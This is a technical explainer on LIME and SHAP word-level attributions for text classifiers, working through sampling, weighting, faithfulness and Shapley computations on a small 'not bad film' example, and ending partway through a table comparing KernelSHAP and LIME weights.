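# SHAP and LIME explanations of text classifiers: assumptions, failure modes and tests of faithfulness

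## What does a word-level explanation of a text classifier claim?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label from a fixed list to a piece of text. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, a review as favourable or unfavourable, or a news story by its topic. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, describes classification as central to language processing. Most current classifiers are neural networks with many millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting the parameters why a classifier labelled a particular review unfavourable.

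LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two of the most widely used methods for explaining a text classifier's decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Both methods hide some of the words, run the classifier again and record how its score changes. From many such runs, each method calculates an attribution for every word, a number that represents the word's contribution to that prediction. Users mostly see these numbers as a heat-map over the text.

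Small text classifiers trained for a single task are still sensible to deploy, even now that large language models are available, so they still need explaining. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared such classifiers with prompted large models on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia categories. Prompting did worse or only marginally better, and at scale it cost up to a hundred times as much.

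### From text to score

The classifier cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a score for each label, usually a probability. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example in the SHAP documentation, applies a small sentiment model to two film reviews. The model gives them probabilities of 0.924 and 0.982 of being positive. These scores can also be expressed as logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The two reviews have logits of 2.50 and 3.98. They differ by less than 0.06 in probability but by about 1.5 in logits, because the logit changes faster as p approaches 0 or 1.

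Both methods are local, meaning that they explain the score of one text, not the classifier as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word that matters around one text may be unimportant overall, and vice versa. The methods are also post-hoc, meaning that people apply them to a finished classifier instead of building the classifier so that its workings are readable from the start. They are model-agnostic because they don't need access to the inside of the classifier, although some variants of SHAP exploit the structure of particular models. The software described in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* accepts any function that takes a list of strings and outputs scores. The explanation can therefore be about words even when the classifier itself computes with long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

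### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other existing methods all produce the same kind of object, and that this object is itself a small model. Its input is a mask, a list of ones and zeros with a one for every word kept and a zero for every word hidden. Its output is a sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here z′ is the mask, M is the number of words, and φᵢ is the attribution of word i. The base value, φ₀, is the output of g when every word is hidden. Each z′ᵢ is either one or zero, so a word adds its whole attribution or nothing. Comparing g with the classifier f also requires a rule for turning a mask back into a text that f can take. Lundberg and Lee write this rule as h_x, where the subscript shows that it is specific to x, the text being explained. The aim is for g(z′) to be close to f(h_x(z′)), at least for masks that hide few words.

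In an example from SHAP's documentation, an emotion classifier scores the text "i didnt feel humiliated" for sadness. The base value is a logit of −1.84. "Humiliated" adds 6.54 and "feel" adds 1.22, while "i" and "didnt" subtract 0.20 and 0.09. The total is 5.63, which is the classifier's logit for sadness on the full text and corresponds to a probability above 0.99. Lundberg and Lee call this exact match "local accuracy". SHAP guarantees it by construction, whereas LIME fits a linear model whose output should only come close.

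The negation gets an attribution close to zero. The classifier may ignore negation, or the negation may have large effects that cancel out. We can't tell which from the four numbers alone.

### A classifier small enough to print

In this invented example, a classifier of film reviews receives the text "not bad film", which is short enough to show every score. Each of the three words can be kept or deleted, which gives eight combinations. The set of words kept is called a coalition, a term from game theory, and the value function, v(S), gives the classifier's score for each coalition S. The masks in the table list the words in the order "not", "bad", "film".

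| Mask | Words kept | Positive score v(S) | Same score as a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | (none) | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 0 0 | not | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0 1 0 | bad | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 0 0 1 | film | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 1 0 | not bad | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 1 0 1 | not film | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0 1 1 | bad film | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 1 1 1 | not bad film | 0.8 | 1.39 |

The word "film" never changes the score. "Not" alone lowers it slightly and "bad" alone lowers it a lot, but together they raise it to 0.8. This is roughly how a classifier of English should behave.

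No sum of a base value and one attribution per word reproduces all eight rows of the table. With a base value of 0.5 and attributions of −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0 for "film", the sum matches six rows exactly, but it gives 0.0 for the two rows that contain "not bad", where the classifier gives 0.8. Other numbers would fit those two rows better and other rows worse, so whoever designs the method has to decide how much each row matters.

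### Three choices behind every attribution

That decision is one of three that *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies in 26 existing explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Each method needs a removal rule, an output to explain, and a way to summarise how that output changes. These choices are independent, so any removal rule can be used with any summary. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices.

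**The removal rule** determines what replaces a hidden word. The toy example deletes the word, but most classifiers also accept a mask token or some other filler. In SHAP's sentiment example, the sentence "I like this movie." has a logit of 5.16. Replacing "like" and "this" with a mask token each lowers the logit to 0.60 (a probability of 0.65), while replacing both words with a single ellipsis lowers it only to 4.22 (a probability of 0.99). The contribution attributed to "like this" therefore depends heavily on the filler.

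**The output explained** is usually the score of one label, but the scale varies. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME on the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the logit or a similar raw score as its standard. The ranking of the words can change with the scale. In the second film review from SHAP's documentation, "Worth" has the largest attribution in probabilities, at 0.164, and "but" has −0.114. In logits, "but" has the largest attribution in size, at −1.74, and "Worth" is fourth, at 1.25. Some of this change may come from the software, which grouped the words into different phrases in the two runs. The documentation recommends logits on the basis that probabilities are not additive and that the conversion makes the attributions sum correctly. That reason seems slightly off, since SHAP's attributions add up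 to the output on either scale. A better reason is that independent pieces of evidence add together in logits, while the same evidence changes a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1.

**The summary** turns the scores of all the coalitions into one number per word. The simplest summary starts from the full text and removes one word at a time. In the toy example this gives "not" 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and "bad" 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so both words appear to support the positive label. Starting from the empty text and adding one word at a time gives "not" −0.1 and "bad" −0.4, so both appear to count against it. Both calculations are correct and use the same table of scores. LIME and SHAP use more than one comparison per word. LIME fits a weighted linear model to the scores of many coalitions, and SHAP averages the change that a word makes over all the orders in which the words could be added.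 Their results are still summaries, and each method weights the coalitions in its own way.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask anyone who publishes a heat-map to state the choices behind it. The arithmetic above seems to support them. "The word 'bad' contributed 0.4" is a definite claim that can be true or false only if we also specify the removal rule, the output and the summary.

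### Faithful, plausible, and neither of these causal

A statement that is true of a few masked texts may still be a poor guide to the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that earlier papers had often treated as one: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses both definitions unchanged, although it concerns a quite different technique.

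An explanation can help users spot a classifier's errors without being faithful to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting errors, because the sensible-looking heat-maps would go with the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need one.

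They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it must be wrong on some inputs, as the additive formula was on two rows of the toy table. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some texts but not for similar ones. Asking whether LIME or SHAP is faithful is therefore not very useful without specifying the classifier and the texts.

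LIME and SHAP have access only to texts and scores, so they cannot distinguish one "reasoning process" from another that produces the same scores. Two classifiers could both return the eight scores in the table, one because it has learned how negation works and the other because it has memorised the phrase "not bad". Apart from sampling noise, a given method will assign both the same attributions. Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions researchers make when they test faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't defend this assumption, and it looks doubtful. For LIME and SHAP, it is safer to define faithfulness more modestly, as how well the explanation reflects the model's behaviour when words are removed or restored.

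Even an attribution that is right about the model is not a claim about causes in the world. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, and trained a model to predict who would renew. SHAP's attributions correctly showed that more bug reports raised the model's predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, however, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they encountered and reported more bugs, but they renewed anyway. A manager who introduced bugs because of these attributions would have reduced renewals.

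### What people want the explanations for

The best-known use of these explanations is finding shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on texts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked wrong, which was useful because it revealed a fault in the classifier and its data. Mistakes are also fairly easy to catch in this use, since anyone who doubts the finding can count the word in the training data, or delete it and run the classifier again.

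Auditors need more from an explanation. They may want to know whether a moderation filter reacts to abuse or merely to the names of certain groups, and classifiers that sort legal documents raise similar concerns. A suspicious word highlighted in the heat-map gives an auditor something to follow up, but a heat-map without suspicious words is much weaker evidence, because a word can influence the score and still get an attribution near zero.

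People also use explanations to justify a decision to those who must accept it or act on it, and unfaithful explanations do the most harm in this use. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since a bizarre heat-map would at least make the judge suspicious.

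## How does LIME explain a text, and when is its answer right?

The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" was 94% accurate on held-out newsgroup posts. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested it on 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism, where it was only 57.3% accurate and guessing would give 50%. They trained a second version after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand. It scored 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Removing the message headers did not fix the first classifier, because it then relied on the names of frequent posters.

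The 2016 experiments mostly tested whether LIME's numbers help people notice such problems, which is a separate question from whether the numbers are right.

### The original experiments on text

In one experiment, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of the two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world. They knew a little about religion and were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side for six posts, with six words per explanation, and each condition had 100 people. Most chose correctly. People also did well with explanations from a simpler "greedy" method, which keeps removing the most influential word until the label changes, but LIME's explanations worked better. People did better when an algorithm picked posts whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible than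 when they saw random posts.

Another group of workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained it separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. Two more rounds, with five new people for each classifier, produced 50 and then 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen them. When the algorithm chose the posts, workers had removed about 200 words per classifier by the end, and at least half of the workers had removed 174 of those.

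Two further experiments used simulated users, on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. In one, the experimenters labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user had to identify such predictions from the explanations alone. LIME did better than three alternatives for all four types of classifier. In the other, the experimenters added ten meaningless words that were associated with one label in the training data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of classifiers that were equally accurate on validation data but differed in accuracy by at least five percentage points on the test data. Simulated users again chose the better classifier more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's.

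Only one experiment compared the explanations with a known answer. It used logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words in any one review, and measured how many of those words appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. The greedy method did much worse on the decision trees, since deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

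This is good evidence for classifiers of that kind, but they are close to the easiest possible test cases. The measure also ignores the size and sign of each word's weight, so an explanation that listed the right ten words but got half the signs wrong would score 100%.

### From one text to 5,000

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the default LIME software creates samples by deleting words from a text. For a review with 30 distinct words, the program draws a number from 1 to 30, each equally likely, and picks that many of the distinct words at random. It deletes every occurrence of each chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times, all ten are deleted. Samples that lose 1, 15 or all 30 distinct words are therefore equally common, whereas deciding whether to delete each word by a coin toss would make nearly every sample lose about half of them.

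The program repeats this until it has 5,000 samples, runs the classifier on each one and records the probability of the label. According to LIME's documentation, the first sample should be the original text. Collecting these probabilities takes most of the time. In 2016 a laptop took less than three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 samples, but explaining a large neural network's prediction can take far longer.

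Each sample then gets a weight, so that texts close to the original count for more. Closeness here means cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If the program has deleted s of the d distinct words, the distance between the sample's mask and the mask of the full text is

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

and the weight of the sample is

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν determines how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. Its default value is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the code multiplies the distance by 100. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, so a review without "the" gets the same weight as one without "terrible".

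Next, the program fits the surrogate model, choosing a base value β₀ and one coefficient βⱼ per word to minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where yᵢ is the classifier's score for sample i and zᵢⱼ is one if word j is still in it. The last term makes this a ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. By default λ is 1, which hardly matters next to a sum over 5,000 samples.

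The user sees only the largest coefficients, often ten of them. To choose which words to keep, LIME adds words to the model one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise it fits the model to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. The 2016 paper used a third method, so "LIME" refers to a family of closely related procedures.

### What the coefficients converge to

Random sampling adds noise to LIME's coefficients, but Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, provided that the classifier's score is bounded, as a probability always is. Their analysis does not cover how LIME selects words.

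Their theorem also gives a number of samples that is certain to be enough, and it's enormous. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by 512. It also contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which at the default bandwidth is e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹. Nobody should take this as advice about how many samples to draw. The two authors suspect that the dependence on length is much too pessimistic, and their experiments support them. On a restaurant review with 29 distinct words, repeated runs with 5,000 samples agreed closely with the theoretical values, whereas runs with 50 samples varied wildly. A review with 52 distinct words looked no worse. (How much the explanations vary between runs on real classifiers is a separate empirical question.)

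LIME's coefficients can converge to stable values without being right. To check whether they are right, we need classifiers whose workings we already know, and for these the theory is fairly reassuring. If the classifier returns 1 when "food" is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives "food" a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If the rule requires several words together, those words get clearly positive coefficients and the others get small ones.

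LIME's coefficients for more complicated rules follow from linearity. If a classifier's score is the sum of two simpler scores, each word's coefficient is the sum of its coefficients for those two scores. A random forest averages the scores of its trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees, apart from sampling noise.

The remaining result concerns linear classifiers that read a text as a list of TF-IDF values. The TF-IDF value of a word is high if the word is frequent in this text and rare in the collection as a whole. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau study, the program also rescales each text's values so that their squares add up to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each word's value by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so there is an obviously correct attribution for each word, namely the product of the two. For long texts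 and a large bandwidth, LIME gives approximately

1.36 × (the classifier's coefficient) × (the word's TF-IDF value)

The 1.36 comes from the rescaling, which raises the values of the remaining words when others are removed, to keep the sum of squares at 1. In the samples that contain a given word, its value is about 1.22 times its value in the full text. In the samples that also contain a second given word, the ratio is about 1.15, because fewer words are missing. The regression combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. So LIME's coefficients are about a third too large for the full text, but their ranking and signs are correct.

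### The toy example, with a word that does nothing

The three-word review "not bad film" shows what happens when the words interact. To keep the arithmetic short, take an infinite bandwidth, so that all samples weigh the same, and leave out the ridge penalty. Assume also that the program never runs the classifier on the full text. (One full text among 5,000 samples makes almost no difference.) A third of the samples lose one word, a third lose two and a third lose all three:

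| Text after deletion | Score | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 1/9 |
| not film | 0.4 | 1/9 |
| bad film | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| not | 0.4 | 1/9 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| film | 0.5 | 1/9 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 1/3 |

With exactly three words, it so happens that the presence of one word in a sample is uncorrelated with the presence of another. Each coefficient is then simply the average score of the samples with the word minus the average score of the samples without it:

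| Word | Average with it | Average without it | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.533 | 0.367 | +0.167 |
| bad | 0.333 | 0.467 | −0.133 |
| film | 0.333 | 0.467 | −0.133 |

The classifier ignores "film", yet "film" gets the same coefficient as "bad". This happens because every sample loses at least one word, so "not" and "bad" survive together only when "film" is deleted. The highest score in the table therefore always occurs when "film" is absent, and the regression can't separate the effect of keeping "not" and "bad" together from the effect of deleting "film". If a quarter of the samples kept every word and the rest were split as before, the coefficients would be 0.3 for "not" and exactly zero for both "bad" and "film".

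We can follow this leak into longer texts. The toy classifier's score is equal to

0.5 − 0.1 × [not] − 0.4 × [bad] + 0.8 × [not and bad]

where each bracket is one if the words in it are present. By linearity, LIME's explanation is the sum of its explanations of these terms. It recovers the single-word terms exactly, so the whole leak comes from the last one. Suppose now that the review has d distinct words and the classifier ignores all of them except "not" and "bad". The formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau then give each ignored word a coefficient of −0.8/(d(d − 1)). That is −0.133 for three words, −0.009 for ten and −0.001 for thirty.

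Their general result is that such leaks shrink at least as fast as one over the length of the text. Here the leak into each ignored word shrinks faster, but a longer text has more ignored words, so the total shrinks as one over the length and is roughly 0.8/d once the text is long. The effect of one word pair is negligible in a long review. Leaks are a bigger risk for short texts, such as headlines and search queries, and for classifiers with many interactions, whose leaks may add up or cancel.

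For tabular data, LIME provably gives zero weight to any feature the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau report that they could not prove the same for text, and the toy example shows that it is false there.

### How near is near?

Many of LIME's samples differ from the original text by far more than the word or two that "local" in its name suggests. LIME draws the number of deleted words uniformly, so about half of the samples lose at least half of the original's distinct words. Only the weights favour samples with fewer deletions. The weight formula gives the following values at the default bandwidth and at a much smaller one.

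| Share of distinct words deleted | Weight at ν = 0.25 | Weight at ν = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | below 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.14 | practically 0 |
| 100% | 0.0003 | practically 0 |

At the default setting, a review that has lost half its words gets half the weight of the intact one. For long texts, slightly more than half of the total weight goes to samples that have lost at least a quarter of their words. Many of these samples can't be natural sentences, which is one reason some later variants of LIME use a language model to produce the neighbouring texts.

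A smaller bandwidth ν would make the explanation more local, but fewer samples would carry much weight, so the coefficients would be noisier. The convergence bound also grows very large as ν shrinks. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they write that the default "does not seem satisfactory in many respects". In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. According to the documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

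The same thing happens in the toy example. At the default bandwidth, again without the ridge penalty, the coefficients become +0.37 for "not", +0.07 for "bad" and −0.14 for "film". "Bad" now counts slightly for the positive label instead of against it, although the classifier and the text are unchanged. With an infinite bandwidth, the regression includes many samples where "bad" appears without "not" and lowers the score. The default bandwidth gives more weight to samples that lose only one word, including "not bad", which scores 0.8. I don't think either sign is the correct one, because they describe the effect of "bad" under different weightings of the samples.

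LIME's coefficients can look sensible yet describe something other than the text being explained. One rule in the theoretical analysis returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If a long review contains all three words, deleting "about" or "everything" does not change the result, because "food" alone is enough to return 1. With a large bandwidth, LIME's coefficients are nevertheless about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two, because many samples lack "food" and their score depends on the other words. These coefficients describe the rule reasonably well, but it is at least debatable whether they show which words this prediction depended on.

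### Word order and transformers

When LIME deletes words, the rest stay in their original order, which the classifier can use. The surrogate model receives only a list of which distinct words are present, so it has one coefficient for "good" even if a review mentions a good cast at the start and the lack of a good ending later. According to ELI5, such a surrogate may be too weak to imitate a classifier that takes a word into account at the beginning of a document but not at the end. ELI5 offers one surrogate that distinguishes positions, though it adds noise and needs more samples, and another that also uses pairs of neighbouring words. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME's text explainer, keeps the default bandwidth of 25 and 5,000 samples but by default does not treat a text as an unordered collection of words.

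Word order is also one reason to be careful about applying the theory to transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Convergence and linearity should still hold, since they seem to require only a score that is a bounded function of the mask, and a transformer's score meets that condition for a fixed text and removal rule. But the results about correct recovery concern single-word rules, small combinations of words and linear classifiers. We could in principle write a transformer's scores for one review as a sum of terms for combinations of words, like the four terms of the toy classifier. However, a review with 30 distinct words might need more than a billion terms, and nothing guarantees that the terms for large combinations are small enough to ignore.

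*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) took a step towards real transformers by studying a network with a single layer of attention, which gives each token a weight and mixes the tokens' contributions accordingly. In the paper's version of LIME, a placeholder token replaces each deleted word. For long texts, a word's coefficient is approximately proportional to what the word contributes to the score through attention minus what the placeholder would contribute in the same position. This difference is a sensible thing to measure, and better than the attention weights, which are never negative and ignore what later parts of the network do with a token. However, a word can get a coefficient near zero because the placeholder happens to have the same effect.

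The proof requires every token to be distinct, although the formula also fitted real reviews with repeated words quite well. The restriction to one layer is more serious. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer in a deeper network, and that their assumptions may fail if it has further non-linear steps. Transformers used in practice have many layers, each with such steps, and I know of no proof that LIME's coefficients are right for them.

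A user can check how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested measuring the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. LIME returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces, and the surrogate's score for the original text. In the toy example with infinite bandwidth, R² is 0.34 and the surrogate gives "not bad film" a score of 0.36, where the classifier gives 0.8. At the default bandwidth the surrogate's score is 0.53. Either gap from the classifier's score is reason enough to distrust the coefficients. A close fit would be more encouraging, but only about the sampled texts, most of which are missing a large share of the original words.

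## What does SHAP compute, and how is it computed for text?

At both bandwidths, LIME's surrogate model gave "not bad film" a much lower score than the classifier did, and it gave "film" a negative coefficient although the classifier ignores that word. SHAP's attributions, as Lundberg and Lee define them, have neither fault. They are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the words and the proceeds are the classifier's score.

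### An average over orders

Start with the empty text and add the words one at a time. Each word changes the score when it joins, and the changes add up to the difference between the score of the full text and that of the empty text. The size of a word's change depends on which words are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. "Not bad film" has six:

| Order of joining | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" | Change from "film" |
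|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The averages add up to 0.3, the difference between the scores for the full text (0.8) and the empty text (0.5). "Film" gets zero because it never changes the score. "Bad" also gets zero because it raises the score by 0.4 in half of the orders and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half.

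Many orders involve the same comparison, so it is shorter to sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain word i. The words in S can precede word i in |S|! orders, the remaining words can follow it in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are M! orders altogether. With three words, the weight is 1/3 if S has no words or two words, and 1/6 if it has one. For "not" this gives −0.1/3 + 0.7/6 − 0.1/6 + 0.7/3 = 0.3, as before. (Anyone who checks this against the 2017 paper should use its formula for "Shapley regression values". The formula in the paper's uniqueness theorem counts word i as part of the coalition but keeps the weights for a coalition without it.)

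A word is equally likely to be added first, last or anywhere in between. In a 30-word review, the change from adding a word to the other 29 therefore has a weight of only 1/30 in the word's Shapley value, as does the change from adding it to an empty text. SHAP is also a local method, but it doesn't give more weight to texts closer to the original, whereas LIME does.

### What the uniqueness theorem settles

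Lundberg and Lee use a theorem about three properties to justify averaging over orders rather than summarising the table of scores in some other way. Local accuracy requires the sum to match the classifier's output exactly. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the original input to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a word adds at least as much to every coalition in a second classifier as in the first, its attribution is no lower in the second.

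Missingness has no effect when every word being explained is present in the text. It is easy to confuse with a useful property of Shapley values, that a word which never changes the score gets zero. That property, which "film" illustrates, follows from the Shapley formula rather than from missingness.

According to the theorem, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have all three properties. Any method that gives other values, including LIME, therefore violates local accuracy or consistency.

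The three properties are not enough to determine Shapley values. For example, a rule that adds the words only in reading order gives "not" −0.1, "bad" +0.4 and "film" 0. These numbers add up correctly, and the rule is consistent because a word that adds more to every coalition also adds more to the coalition of words before it. But the numbers are not Shapley values. Adding symmetry to the list excludes this rule and closes the gap. Symmetry requires that two words which make the same difference to every coalition get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 theorem by Young that includes symmetry as a condition. They argue that it is redundant in their setting, but the reading-order rule seems to be a counterexample. Symmetry matters here because the SHAP software's default method for text does not satisfy it.

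A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the value function as given, which Lundberg and Lee acknowledge with the phrase "for a given simplified input mapping". In the toy example, the Shapley values in probabilities are +0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". In logits they are +1.59 and −0.20, so "bad" now counts against the positive label. Changing the removal rule also changes the values. If hidden words were replaced with a filler that made the classifier score "bad" without "not" at 0.3 instead of 0.1, "not" would get +0.2 and "bad" +0.1 in probabilities. All of these are Shapley values with the required properties, so the theorem is no basis for preferring one set. It settles only the summary, which is one of the three choices that Covert and colleagues identified.

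Lundberg and Lee make their own choice of value function, which is part of their definition of SHAP. The value of a coalition is the classifier's expected output given the features in it:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S ]

For text, this means averaging the classifier's score over all texts that contain the kept words in their original positions, with each text weighted by its probability given those words. The base value is the average score over all texts. Since this is hard to compute, the paper offers two simplifications. The first fills in the hidden features without regard to the kept ones, which makes the value function marginal instead of conditional. The second also assumes that the classifier is linear, and sets each hidden feature to its average. This works for numeric features such as a patient's age or blood pressure, but words such as "good" and "bad" have no average.

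The paper also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one story, a patient's sickness score was 5 if the patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values for a patient with both are 1 and 1. In the second story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $1 for each correct answer by the best scorer, or $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers among the 30 people given the first story and the 52 given the second agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. This is some evidence that the properties match people's idea of fair credit. It has little bearing on faithfulness, because the participants already knew the rules that determined the score and the payment.

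### From every coalition to a sample

An exact calculation needs the score of every coalition, and M words have 2^M coalitions. That is 8 for the toy text, 32,768 for 15 words and more than a billion for 30. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining a review from 200 masked versions of it took about 3.5 seconds on a data-centre GPU, with a classifier built on BERT, a fairly small transformer. At that speed, an exact explanation of a 30-word sentence would take about seven months.

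Shapley values are quicker to compute for some classifiers. If the score is a linear function of word counts, and the counts are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee give a word's Shapley value as its coefficient times the difference between its count in this text and its average count. For example, if "awful" has a coefficient of −2 and occurs 0.1 times in the average review, its value is −1.8 in a review that contains it once and +0.2 in a review that doesn't contain it. Under this value function, then, even an absent word can receive credit. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee propose Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and passes them backwards from layer to layer, with a linear approximation at each step.

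For any other classifier, the simplest approach is permutation sampling, which averages over a random sample of orders. Each order requires about one run of the classifier per word and gives an estimate for every word. The changes within each order add up to the right total, so local accuracy holds however few orders are used, but the individual estimates can still be poor. In the toy example, each order gives "bad" either +0.4 or −0.4 when the true value is 0. With 25 orders the standard error is 0.08, and halving it takes four times as many orders.

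### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's procedure, a weighted linear regression on masks, yields Shapley values if the weights are right. There must be no ridge penalty, and a mask that keeps |S| of the M words must get the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| words out of M. This method is KernelSHAP. For the empty text and the full text, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression must match the classifier exactly on both. This amounts to two constraints:

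φ₀ = v(no words) and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M = v(all words)

In practice, the software uses the constraints to eliminate two unknowns before it fits the rest.

The toy example is small enough to solve by hand. With three words, the formula gives each of the six remaining masks a weight of 1/3. The constraints fix the base value at 0.5 and the sum of the attributions at 0.3. If a is the attribution of "not", the squared error on the text "not" is (0.4 − 0.5 − a)² = (a + 0.1)². On "bad film", the surrogate's output is 0.5 plus the attributions of the other two words, which must sum to 0.3 − a, so the squared error is (0.1 − 0.8 + a)² = (a − 0.7)². The errors on the other four masks can be written without a. The sum of the two squares is smallest halfway between −0.1 and 0.7, at a = 0.3. The same steps give zero for "bad" and for "film".

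For longer texts, SHAP's weights differ sharply from LIME's. The table shows the total weight of all masks of each size for a text of 15 distinct words. The totals account for LIME sampling every number of deletions equally often. Only the relative values within each column matter.

| Words kept, out of 15 | KernelSHAP | LIME at its default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | infinite | 1.00, but a single sample |
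| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0003 |

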